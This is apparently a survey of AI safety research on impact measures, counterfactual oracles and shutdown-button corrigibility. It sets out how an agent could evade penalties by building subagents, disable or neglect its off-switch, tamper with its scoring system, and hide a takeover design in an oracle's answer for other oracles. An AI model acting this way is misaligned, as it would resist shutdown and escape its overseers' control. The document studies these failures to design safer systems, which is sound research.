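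A penalty meant to stop the agent from gaining an ability now only stops the subagent from using it in certain ways. Armstrong compares the result to his "twenty billion questions", which checks a long list of facts about the world. But he chose those facts so that almost any attempt to gain power would disturb some of them. A designer who expects the penalty to limit power directly has no reason to choose auxiliary goals that way, so the subagent might become very powerful without achieving any of them.

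### Penalties on lost abilities

Penalties on losses are much harder to escape. Armstrong changes the gridworld so that the subagent has no legs and the agent must give it its own legs. The red button is 15 moves away, and the agent can't reach it without legs, so what it could get for R falls from γ¹⁵ to zero and it incurs a penalty. It can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys its orders, since it could then order the subagent to press the button. But in that case nothing has been lost, because the two robots can still reach the button.

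An agent and its subagent together can always do at least as much as the agent alone, so if the agent's own abilities haven't fallen below the baseline, the pair's haven't either. But limiting the agent's own gains doesn't limit the pair's, because the pair's abilities can grow enormously while the agent's own stay the same.

AUP penalises both gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve R, so the agent must keep that ability unchanged. Armstrong compares this to a person who must keep little cash in their pocket but always be able to get more, and so spends the cash and carries a bank card. In the gridworld, a subagent with the only pair of legs could stay close to the red button and, if ordered to press it, always take exactly eight turns to do so. In his most extreme version, the agent sits in a box inside a powerful subagent, which has promised to obey the agent in circumstances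 that will never arise.

Armstrong argues more generally that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce it without a second robot by restricting its own future actions. If the agent could lock its legs so that it can't turn while walking, it could take the short route itself, because it would no longer be able to turn towards the red button. So even a perfect method of detecting subagents wouldn't close the loophole.

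### Three measures compared

Armstrong asks whether the agent can build a subagent without incurring a significant penalty and, separately, whether it gains anything by doing so. He originally gave one set of answers for each measure, but Krakovna pointed out that the answers also depend on the baseline. Armstrong addressed this in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent? | Does the subagent defeat the penalty with stepwise inaction? | Does it defeat the penalty with the inaction baseline? |
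|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Under the "twenty billion questions" measure, an agent can build a subagent inside its sealed box without penalty, because this doesn't change the air pressure in Dhaka or any other quantity being measured. But the agent gains nothing, because the penalty also counts whatever the subagent changes. Relative reachability also doesn't penalize building a subagent if the description of states leaves out the agents themselves, because every state remains as reachable as before.

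An attainable utility penalty makes it harder to build a subagent, because having one usually makes an agent more powerful. Armstrong's claim that an agent could "probably" still build one without penalty rests on his worked examples and on the lack of a proof that it's impossible. That lack is weak evidence that an agent could do it in the real world, where it would have to design the subagent's program around many goals and couldn't predict everything. But the agent only needs to build a subagent with a lower penalty than the useful actions the designers had in mind, because they have to set the penalty weight low enough to allow those actions.

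With the stepwise baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues favoured in 2018, an agent can use a subagent to avoid the penalty even under the "twenty billion questions" measure, which compares a very large number of facts about the world. The agent does nothing while the subagent acts, so its behaviour always matches a baseline in which it does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein's original version of the measure, which compares the world with one where nobody turned the AI on, doesn't have this problem.

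Armstrong calls a measure indexical if it depends on what one particular agent can do. Relative reachability and attainable utility are both indexical, but he thinks subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility much more. In *Subagents and impact measures*, his summary of the series, he explains that attainable utility was meant to control an agent by limiting its power, and a subagent mostly removes that limit. Relative reachability was meant to keep the agent able to reach many states, and with the inaction baseline it still does.

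The difference depends on whether a measure penalises gains and has little to do with whether it counts states or reward functions. A designer could make attainable utility robust to subagents by penalising only losses. But the penalty on gains, the part a subagent can evade, is what kept the agent from disabling its off-switch in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds.

### Proposed repairs

A designer could add the subagent's abilities to the penalty, but would then have to say in advance what counts as a subagent, which Armstrong considers very difficult. A subagent might have no choices and just roll straight ahead like a boulder. It makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it decided to turn south. Armstrong sees no clear difference between a boulder that can't turn because of its momentum and a robot that can't turn because of its program.

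A commenter under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* thought that well-chosen auxiliary goals would catch most subagents, as long as the penalty simulated the future under inaction. For example, one goal could reward any state other than the one just before the subagent existed. If the agent builds nothing and waits, that state continues, but an active subagent soon changes it, which triggers the penalty. The designer only has to recognise the original state, not a subagent.

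Armstrong answered that a penalty for building a subagent deters the agent only if it is larger than the penalty for other useful actions. An intelligent subagent can adjust the auxiliary values far more finely than an ordinary action can, so building one might incur the smallest penalty. The commenter agreed that the two penalties had to be compared and added a reason an agent might build a subagent. With the stepwise baseline and forward simulation, an agent driving on a winding road can incur a penalty every time it turns the wheel. If it builds a subagent to drive, it can stop acting, and these repeated penalties end.

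Another commenter traced the loophole to the term Q_R(s, ∅), which is how well the agent could achieve R after doing nothing, and asked about deleting it. The penalty would then no longer vanish when the agent did nothing. But the commenter saw that the agent would also have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at achieving R, since the formula doesn't distinguish between a person and a subagent. Turner replied that the change would stop people from actually achieving R if the agent could observe the whole world state, but he thought the idea might be decent if the agent could observe only part of it.

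The same commenter suspected that any robust measure would need something like the complicated rules people use to assign responsibility. For example, whether parents are responsible when their son breaks a vase depends partly on his age. Turner called responsibility a red herring and pointed out that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. They did work in SafeLife, but its tasks didn't test whether an agent would build another agent to avoid the penalty.

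Another suggestion was to compare the current state with the previous one instead of with inaction. Armstrong objected that this would penalise changes caused only by the passage of time and wouldn't stop the agent from building a subagent.

The most direct fix is to combine the inaction baseline with a penalty that doesn't refer to any particular agent, so that a change counts the same whoever causes it. But this brings back the inaction baseline's problems, such as offsetting, and gives up the direct limit on power that made attainable utility attractive. It also means relying on measures like Armstrong's own, which he wrote had "only worked in narrow circumstances" and needed tricks to produce anything useful.

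### Turner's repair and later work

Turner hoped to solve the problem with his version for very capable agents, which uses the task itself as the auxiliary goal. A subagent could then keep the penalty at zero only by stopping the agent from getting better at its task. Turner expected this to make the subagent pointless, because the agent would build one only to do better at the task.

Armstrong found a way round this too. Suppose the agent needs ten turns to build a subagent that will pursue the task. It programs the subagent to hold the agent back for one turn if the subagent is finished on time, and to start work immediately if it is finished a turn late. At each step, the agent then expects the same result whether it keeps building or pauses, so building incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing from then on.

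Turner included this argument in an appendix to his proposal and largely accepted Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent can restrict its own future. The problem had survived all his other improvements, which he took as evidence, though not strong evidence, that it was harder. He didn't expect it to doom the approach. His version also has a separate drawback, which a critic illustrated with an AI whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. The AI would incur a penalty for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at the task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic.

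In 2023, Naiff and Goel still described subagents as a way around any indexical measure that discourages gains in ability. Tuning the penalty weight can't fix this by itself, because a penalty of zero stays zero at any weight. The scoring functions in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* might help more, because a function that scored the state of the world instead of a single agent's abilities could in principle reflect what a subagent does.

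Some work on corrigibility places requirements directly on subagents. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line controlled by a subagent. One kind of subagent halts production when the agent sends a stop signal, the other kind never stops, and both cost the same to build. After someone presses the stop button, the agent's objective subtracts 20 if the second line produces ten more petrol cars.

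A simpler version of the agent has no preference about which subagent it builds, but the full version avoids building one that can't be stopped. This works without measuring the agent's power because the objective counts the cars no matter who makes them. However, the agent also gains a weak incentive to lobby the people who control the button. The designer also has to know in advance which of a subagent's products to count, which is much easier for a car factory than for an AI that could build almost anything.

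A more ambitious proposal, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), requires that any subagents or successors an agent creates also respect shutdown commands. The agent has five separate objectives, weighted so that deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth and having little impact all take priority over the task. The impact objective is based on AUP, but its auxiliary functions score the state of the world, such as whether the off-switch works. A subagent therefore can't evade the impact objective merely by promising to stand aside if the agent pursues an auxiliary goal.

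However, this objective still uses the stepwise inaction baseline. If the first agent's later actions make no difference, the comparison on those steps misses what the subagent is doing, so protection must come from the penalty for creating the subagent or from the other objectives. Nayebi reports a proof that covers agents that create other agents. It limits the probability of violating any of the safety requirements, and the limit depends on how accurately the agent has learned its objectives and how well it plans.

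That would solve Armstrong's problem within the proof's formal game, for an agent that really has these objectives. Attainable utility would still not be sufficient by itself. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility, although checks over a limited number of steps are possible. A subagent programmed to evade a penalty could be just as hard to check.

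## Oracles that answer as if no one will read the answer

An oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, can't build a subagent itself, but it might persuade people to build one. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape from its sealed box, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it. If escape earns the highest reward, the oracle gives that answer whatever the question.

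An oracle whose only goal is accuracy can still cause trouble, because a forecast can change what it describes. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be self-fulfilling, so a reward for accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. Such a reward could also lead the oracle to make the world easier to predict. Rubi and Johannes point out that life is chaotic, and that the most predictable worlds may be ones where all humans are dead.

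### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time it answers, there is a small random chance of an erasure event, E, which hides the answer from everyone. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If there is an erasure, an automated system stores the answer, waits for the true value, and scores the oracle's accuracy. The reward is

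R = I_E · S(F, o)

where o is the answer, F is the true value, S is the accuracy score, and I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the value it expects. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. Its expected value is −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)², and a forecaster that can't influence F controls only the second term, so it does best by setting o to E(F). Because I_E removes every case in which somebody reads the answer, o can't affect F in the cases that remain, and the oracle's best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

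Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, each company earns a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If the forecast is public, the company earns 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the oracle's forecast. For a company with a fixed profit of 10, a forecast of 17.5 is self-fulfilling, because 7 + 10.5 = 17.5. Publishing a forecast of 10 would raise the profit to 13 and make the forecast wrong.

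Suppose the score is 100 minus the squared error and the chance of erasure is 1 per cent (both invented). An ordinary oracle, scored on what happens after people read its answer, gets 100 for saying 17.5 and only 91 for saying 10. The counterfactual oracle is scored only if the erasure happens. If it says 10, it then scores 100, so its expected reward is 1. If it says 17.5, the profit in the erased case is still 10, so the score is 43.75 and the expected reward is 0.44. The oracle gains nothing from a message that persuades people to release it, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the message. Armstrong and Levinstein's exempted output channel did not restrict the content of the message, whereas this reward removes the oracle's reason to put anything manipulative in it.

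*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network on the company task, letting it learn only when its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but not when the forecast was public. Under the rules of the task, a perfectly trained oracle's public forecasts would be about 23 per cent below the actual profits. The network was far too simple to manipulate anyone, so the experiment shows what such an oracle learns to predict, but not whether a more capable one would behave safely.

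### Answers about a world without the answer

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody received its advice, which is sometimes what people need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that a prediction about a future risk should ideally prevent itself from coming true. If the oracle predicts that a bridge will collapse when nobody hears the warning, people can repair the bridge. But events in the real world must still answer the question when the oracle's answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the oracle's answer stays hidden.

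The design is less useful when people want to know what will happen after they read the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that the counterfactual answer then describes the wrong world, one where nobody learns the answer. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct.

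Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers but keep its influence, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. His oracle reports a set of values that stays correct even if people pick out part of the set and act on that. Several sets may qualify, so a fixed rule selects the smallest. In simple cases, this is a range that starts at the value expected if the oracle gives no answer and ends at the value the forecasts would approach if people kept publishing each one and asking again. For the company with a fixed profit of 10, the forecasts would run 10, 13, 14.8 and so on towards 17.5, so the oracle would report "10 to 17.5".

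That answer is much vaguer than a single forecast. Producing it also requires the oracle to estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, and only the answer it gives can be checked against events. Heitzig leaves open how to make those estimates.

### Too few hidden answers

The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that, in machine learning, an erasure selects a question for training. Because the selection is random and happens after the oracle has answered, the training questions don't differ systematically from the questions whose answers people read.

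With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, however, 10,000 questions provide only about 100 training cases, and each one requires waiting for the outcome. Rubi and Johannes describe this as expensive and slow. Designers could erase answers more often, but people would then get fewer answers. Designers could also train the oracle on historical data first, but that data contains no cases where the oracle's own forecast could have affected the outcome, so it doesn't determine how the oracle will treat such cases later. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the agent's planning model. People then lose no answers, but each answer is only as good as the model's prediction of what would happen if nobody read it.

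People who lose an answer are also likely to ask again. The first oracle can expect this, so its best forecast has to account for the second answer's influence on the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating a question after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably do it anyway, because they would want answers to all their questions, and might rephrase the question. Designers could score the oracle only when every repeated answer is also erased, but if each erasure has a 1 per cent chance, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. The oracle would then be describing a very unusual world in which people keep asking and never get an answer.

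### Caring about more than one question

Giving an oracle zero reward when people read its answer restrains it only if it maximizes its reward for the current question alone. An oracle that also maximized next week's score could use today's answer to make next week's question easier, or to gain control of the scoring system. Shutting it down after each answer wouldn't remove this incentive if its objective included the score of the copy that answers next. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say their designs are safe only if each question is a separate episode, with a reward that doesn't depend on later episodes.

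Commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether training would produce an oracle that treats each prediction separately. One described a procedure that scrambles a network's parameters whenever it fails an episode and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Over time, this tends to keep networks that arrange their own future successes, even though the procedure checks only the current episode. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the network to reduce its error on the current question, so it should discourage giving up accuracy now for a better score later. Another commenter replied that a network might still learn a goal that extends to later episodes, because such a goal could be simpler or more natural. Rubi and Johannes consider it plausible that many training methods produce an oracle that treats predictions separately, but they don't know how to make this more likely.

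Turner pointed out that even within a single episode, a capable oracle might look for a way to tamper with the scoring system, since it is a physical machine. Another participant suggested storing the answer and using a very simple program to compare it with the true value. That would make tampering harder, but training couldn't distinguish an oracle that wants to be accurate from one that wants the machine to output a high score, because they would behave identically until the second oracle found a way to tamper.

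### When there are several oracles

Erasing one oracle's answer doesn't hide other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast, but expects people to see the other oracle's.

The company example shows how much this matters. Suppose two firms' oracles each have an independent 1 per cent chance of erasure, and the public reacts to whatever forecast it sees. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, the second oracle's forecast, b, is still public 99 per cent of the time. The first oracle's best answer is therefore

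0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (7 + 0.6b)

If both oracles reason this way, they settle on about 17.3, almost the same as the self-fulfilling forecast of 17.5. Neither can affect its own score by manipulating anyone, but together they reproduce the kind of prediction the design was supposed to prevent.

The firms could fix this by using the same random draw, so that both answers are withheld together. Both oracles would then forecast 10. But every firm with an influential oracle, including direct competitors, would have to take part.

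Another idea is to have the oracle predict a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes argue that people in that world would still want an answer, so the oracle would predict that they build another one. The second oracle would also predict a world without itself, in which people build a third, and so on, until the chain settled on a self-fulfilling answer. Stipulating that no oracle can exist would stop this, but that world might be too different from the real one to be useful. It is also unclear what would count as an oracle, since ordinary trading programs and even human investors can make self-fulfilling predictions. Designers also can't train an oracle on such a world, because they can't occasionally create one the way they can hide an answer.

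Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing it with a much simpler oracle that always gives a fixed answer. If the simple oracle always forecast a profit of 10, the real oracle would answer 13. This avoids the endless chain and keeps the imagined world close to the real one, but somebody has to choose the fixed answer, and that choice affects the forecast.

### Messages that reward every oracle

Oracles might also cooperate without communicating. Suppose two oracles each hide a design in their answer for an AI that would take over and give the other oracle the highest possible score. If one answer is erased and people read the other, they might build the AI, which would reward the oracle whose answer was erased. An oracle gains nothing directly from its own message, but if it treats its choice as evidence of what similar oracles will choose, it may expect that including the message makes the other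 oracle more likely to include one too.

The message needn't reduce accuracy much, because the oracle could put it in the last decimal places of a number. Rounding would remove most of that space. A design a million bits long would take about 300,000 decimal digits, so a single profit figure rounded to two decimal places could hardly contain it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other type of oracle, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts answers further, to a short list that people believe to be safe. But people read those answers before the oracle is scored, so the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions returns. Several such oracles could also each supply part of a dangerous message, so Armstrong and O'Rourke would check and score each answer before asking the next oracle.

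An oracle that considers only what its answer causes would have no reason to join this kind of exchange. Rubi and Johannes think the safest oracle would ignore both the effects of its answer and what its answer reveals about other oracles, but they don't expect training to produce such an oracle by default.

A hostile agent could also influence an oracle without another oracle's help. The forum post on random training episodes notes that an unfriendly government or AI might control the scoring system by the time the true value is known. An oracle that foresaw this would give whatever answer the future controller wanted to reward. An oracle might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose creators will change its score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that a lucky result from a random number generator could strengthen that suspicion, because such events are easy to arrange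 in a simulation. A very rare erasure might have the same effect.

### Recent work on predictive AI

The question of how a predictor should treat its own influence comes up again in work on the Scientist AI, a proposed system that predicts events but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI might in effect choose among several self-fulfilling predictions.

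In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier research on oracles but ask a different counterfactual question. During training, they would ask the system how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer q, for different values of q. For the company with a fixed profit of 10, the forecast is 7 + 0.6q. This forecast describes a world where people read the answer, so it avoids the main drawback of the counterfactual oracle. The researchers say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem.

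*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea mathematically. It treats the published answer as an intervention, like pushing the needle of a pressure gauge by hand, so the predictor has one correct probability for each possible answer. Training never rewards the predictor for what its published answers bring about. If several answers would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses among them using written criteria that people can inspect. Heitzig offers his smallest-set rule as one such criterion, though he notes that this program is supposed to publish a single answer rather than a set.

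None of these proposals comes with an experiment showing that a trained predictor stops favouring self-fulfilling answers. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if such predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't make them much more common. Their proof covers only a single predictor, and they leave interactions between several predictors to future work.

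## Making an agent indifferent to being switched off

A counterfactual oracle has no reason to manipulate its readers because it gets no reward when they read its answer. This reward scheme doesn't suit an agent that acts in the world, because its operators want it to do its job well until they press the stop button and then stop. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward for stopping, so that it expects the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the button.

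*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) opens with a person holding a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. The threat hardly restrains a very intelligent AI, which only has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person first. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it has no reason to take these precautions.

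Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires that the AI want to keep its off-switch working, even if it can modify itself. Compensation removes the AI's reasons to prevent or cause a press of the switch, but doesn't meet this requirement.

### Calculating the compensation

Soares and colleagues analysed the idea with two utility functions. U_N scores the agent's normal work, and U_S rewards it for shutting down. The agent takes an action a, someone presses the button or doesn't, and then the agent acts again. Its overall utility is

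U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ(a) if somebody does

where θ(a) is the compensation:

θ(a) = E[U_N | unpressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Suppose the agent expects 10 if nobody presses the button and 1 if somebody does (all numbers in these examples are invented). The compensation is 9, so a press also leaves the agent with 10. If the chance of a press is 20 per cent, an agent without compensation expects 8.2, so it would give up 1 to disable the button and get a certain 9. With compensation, it expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables the button. It also gains nothing by pressing the button itself.

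The compensation has to be exact. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, by Koen Holtman, shows this in a simulated car factory where people press a button to end petrol car production. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car before the press, and can spend some of its capacity on lobbying to move the press earlier or later. The agent lobbied for a later press when each electric car built after it earned 1.5, and for an earlier press when each earned 2.5. It stopped lobbying when the reward was exactly 2.

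Designers would need to know the amount of compensation before they started the agent. If people chose the amount when they pressed the button, the agent could try to influence that choice too. Holtman credits Armstrong with the solution of having the agent calculate the compensation itself when someone presses the button.

The agent's incentives also depend on which expectation sets its reward for shutting down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that uses what the agent would expect once it is already in the situation where shutdown happens. Suppose the agent expects 10 if it stays away from the room with the button, but only 6 once it is inside, even if it then avoids shutdown. The naive version gives it 6 for shutting down, so it takes a detour around the room whenever the detour reduces its reward by less than 4. Giving it the 10 it would have expected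 by avoiding shutdown altogether removes this incentive.

### Acting as if nobody will press the button

If p is the probability of a press after action a, the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p) · E[U_N | unpressed, a] + p · (E[U_S | pressed, a] + θ(a)) = E[U_N | unpressed, a]

Everything about the case where the button is pressed cancels out, including p, the chance of a press. The agent therefore doesn't try to change that chance or care what happens after a press.

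Suppose someone offers the agent a bet in which it gains 0.1 if nobody presses the button and loses everything if somebody does. At a 20 per cent chance of a press, an agent without compensation would refuse, because the bet lowers its expected value from 8.2 to 8.08. The indifferent agent accepts, and would do so even if a press were 99 per cent certain, because the bet raises its value in the unpressed case from 10 to 10.1. If somebody then presses the button, the compensation also rises to 10.1, which offsets the loss in the agent's calculation, but the people who own what it staked still lose all of it.

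The agent also has no reason to maintain the button. If a wire comes loose and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent leaves it loose, because a working button matters only if it is pressed, and that case cancels out of the agent's calculation. If the wire is useful for something else, the agent takes it. An agent that can save resources by building a subagent without the shutdown mechanism will also do so. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals had been shown to meet all their requirements, and that even this simple problem remained unsolved.

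Holtman claims that the full design in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* meets all those requirements, including the one about subagents. A critic on LessWrong doubted this because, until somebody presses the button, the agent acts as though it will pursue its normal objective indefinitely. The critic therefore expected it to prefer a machine that builds petrol cars forever to one that switches to electric cars after a press. A defender replied that Holtman's simulated agent faces such a choice and doesn't build the unstoppable machine. But the simulation covers only one small factory, and Holtman later described an agent that provably meets all the requirements and is still less corrigible than people would like.

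The formula has another problem because it conditions on the button's state instead of setting it. Suppose the agent can earn 10 safely, or make an investment that yields 14 or 0 with equal probability. The investment is worth 7 on average, so the agent should refuse it. But the agent could build a device that presses the button whenever the investment fails. Then, if the button is unpressed, the investment must have succeeded, so E[U_N | unpressed] is 14 and the agent invests.

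An intervention prevents this trick. If the agent's model sets the button to "unpressed", the button's state carries no information about the investment, which is worth 7 again. One design based on interventions chooses the action that maximises

E[U_N | do(unpressed), a] + E[U_S | do(pressed), a]

This agent's utility also depends on what happens after a press. It refuses the bet that pays 0.1, because the total would fall from 11 to 10.1. But if the bet paid 2, the total would rise to 12 and the agent would accept, however likely a press was. A large enough gain in normal work can always outweigh the loss of the ability to shut down, unless designers limit the size of U_N.

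Designers could instead rule out every action that scores too low on shutdown, then let the agent choose the best remaining action for its normal work. The agent would refuse both bets, but it might get very little done if all useful work in its environment makes shutdown harder. This approach suits shutdown better than switching the agent to a new productive goal, because preparing to pursue another goal well could use up any amount of resources.

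### Ignoring effects through one channel

Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalised an idea from the AI researcher Chris Olah. The AI maximises some quantity but ignores any effect its actions have through one chosen variable, such as the state of the button. A mixture of actions counts as optimal only if it is the best choice when the chance of a press is held fixed at the level that mixture produces.

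Taylor's example has four actions.

| Action | Does it lead to a press? | Score if unpressed | Score if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the AI always makes 10 paperclips, for instance, somebody always presses the button, and the AI would then do better to shut down. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips half the time. The chance that somebody presses the button is then 50 per cent. With that chance held fixed, shutting down and making 10 paperclips are each worth 5, while destroying the button is worth 4.5 and pressing it is worth 2.5.

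The AI leaves the button alone, but it shuts down when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips when somebody has. Both outcomes score 0, though the AI could have scored 9 by destroying the button.

Taylor also tried a game with ten steps, in which a person presses the button once the AI has made eight paperclips. One optimal policy is to make either seven or eight paperclips, with equal probability, and then shut down. But making seven half the time and ten the other half is equally good by this standard, and under that policy the AI sometimes keeps working after the press. Taylor looked for a rule that would prevent this and remain stable when the AI reflected on it, but didn't find one.

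### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman's agent learns how the real world works but plans in an altered model, where people may still press the stop button but pressing it doesn't affect the agent's ability to act. The agent carries out its plans in the real world, where a separate mechanism makes it do nothing once somebody presses the button. Since preventing a press gains nothing in the planning model, the agent has no direct incentive to prevent one.

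This is safer than hiding the button, because a curious agent would probably discover a hidden button and might then decide to protect itself from it. Holtman's agent can know all about the button, and unlike an agent with utility indifference, it doesn't assume that nobody will press it. It would refuse the bet that pays 0.1, because in its planning model it still loses the stake if someone presses the button.

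But the agent would still start a furnace that explodes when left unattended, because it plans as if it will keep watching the furnace after the button is pressed, when in reality the press stops it. The agent also expects no benefit from keeping the button working, so someone else has to maintain it.

A commenter asked how designers would find the part of a learned model that represents "I get turned off". The agent might represent shutdown in several unconnected ways, or work out the possibility again after designers had deleted it. Holtman would write the overall structure of the planning model by hand and let the agent learn only the details. This makes the problem less likely, but a learning error could still cause it. If the agent wrongly learned that the button sets off explosives in its paperclip factory, it would have a reason to guard the button.

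Holtman also describes an indirect incentive to block access to the button, which remains even if the agent learns everything correctly. The people in the planning model behave like real people, who believe that the button works. An agent that wants paperclips might threaten to kill people unless they help it, and it might predict that they are more likely to give in if it blocks their access to the button first. Holtman therefore adds two automatic stops. One stops the agent after a fixed time, and the other stops it when its expected total reward, which he treats as a measure of its power, exceeds a limit. Like attainable utility preservation, the second stop is based on the idea that a high ability to achieve goals is dangerous in itself.

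### Two agents with a veto

John Wentworth and David Lorell tried to solve the same small problem as Soares and colleagues by splitting the AI into two subagents. Here the word means permanent parts of the AI, not machines that it builds. One subagent maximises normal utility and acts as if nobody will press the button, with certainty. The other maximises shutdown utility and acts as if somebody will certainly press it. The AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it, and otherwise takes a default action.

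The first part of the AI assumes that an intervention has left the button unpressed, and the second assumes that an intervention has pressed it. Because each treats its own case as certain, each is willing to give up all its influence in the other case. They therefore agree that the AI will follow the first part's preferences if nobody presses the button and the second part's if somebody does. Neither has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed, because each assumes that its state is already fixed.

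The veto prevents some of the failures that utility indifference allows. Before the button's state is known, the AI can take only actions that both parts rate at least as good as the default. If the AI proposed to build a machine that ignored the button, the shutdown part would expect that machine to keep running after a press, and would normally veto it. It would also veto the bet that loses everything after a press, as long as the default action would leave something.

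Doing nothing is a poor default action if it already maximizes the shutdown part's utility, because that part can then veto all useful work forever. Designers therefore need a shutdown utility that the AI can increase by acting, and the actions that increase it must be safe. The design also gives the AI no particular reason to protect its operators, so neither part will necessarily veto a plan that happens to kill them.

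Another weakness is that the AI acts on odds it knows to be wrong. Each part treats the button as unconnected to anything that happens earlier, including a person reaching for it. An outsider watching that person could win money from the AI by betting with it on the button. Wentworth and Lorell were least sure of their claim that the AI wouldn't manipulate the button, because bets with outsiders might give it a reason to.

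The basic design allows the button to be pressed at only one moment. To cover more moments, Wentworth and Lorell add a part for each time the first press could come, and one for no press at all. A commenter worried that a part certain of a press at the second step would veto investments that bring a small loss now and a gain later, because it would expect only the loss. Wentworth replied that this depends on the shutdown utility, which needn't count the loss. Another commenter pointed out that the number of parts grows with the number of possible instructions, and any one of them can block a plan.

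### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes giving the agent an easy way to refuse shutdown and rewarding it for not refusing. The method applies to any update of the agent's goal that comes through a proper channel, and treats shutdown as one such update.

With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject an update, and rejecting costs nothing. An agent with an ordinary goal would then have no reason to waste effort on disabling its off-switch, because it could simply refuse. The transformation estimates what each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused. It pays the agent that amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting:

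R_C(s, a) = Q_G(s, a, reject) + δ if the agent accepts updates, and Q_G(s, a, reject) if it doesn't

The agent chooses the action with the highest R_C at the current step and ignores later rewards, so it gains nothing by preserving its goal. It can still carry out long plans because Q_G includes the future value of each action.

Suppose the work is worth 10, disabling the switch reduces that value by 1, and an agent that accepts shutdown has a 20 per cent chance of ending with nothing. With a bonus of 0.5, the values are as follows.

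| Choice | Original goal | After the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work and accept updates | 8 | 10.5 |
| Disable the switch and reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the switch and accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformed agent works, leaves the switch alone and accepts updates. Hudson proves that this holds for any goal that doesn't value resisting updates for its own sake, and that the agent performs as well as the untransformed agent until the first update signal arrives. The performance result assumes that the rest of the world doesn't respond to the agent's goal. The method discourages the agent from blocking update signals only if blocking them has some downside for the agent, so designers have to build the switch so that it does.

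Utility indifference also compensates the agent with the reward it would have expected without a shutdown, but Hudson points out that this gives the agent an incentive to tamper with its own beliefs. If the agent could convince itself just before a button press that it was about to receive a reward of 1,000, its compensation would rise to match. The transformed agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any change the action makes to its beliefs comes too late to affect that reward.

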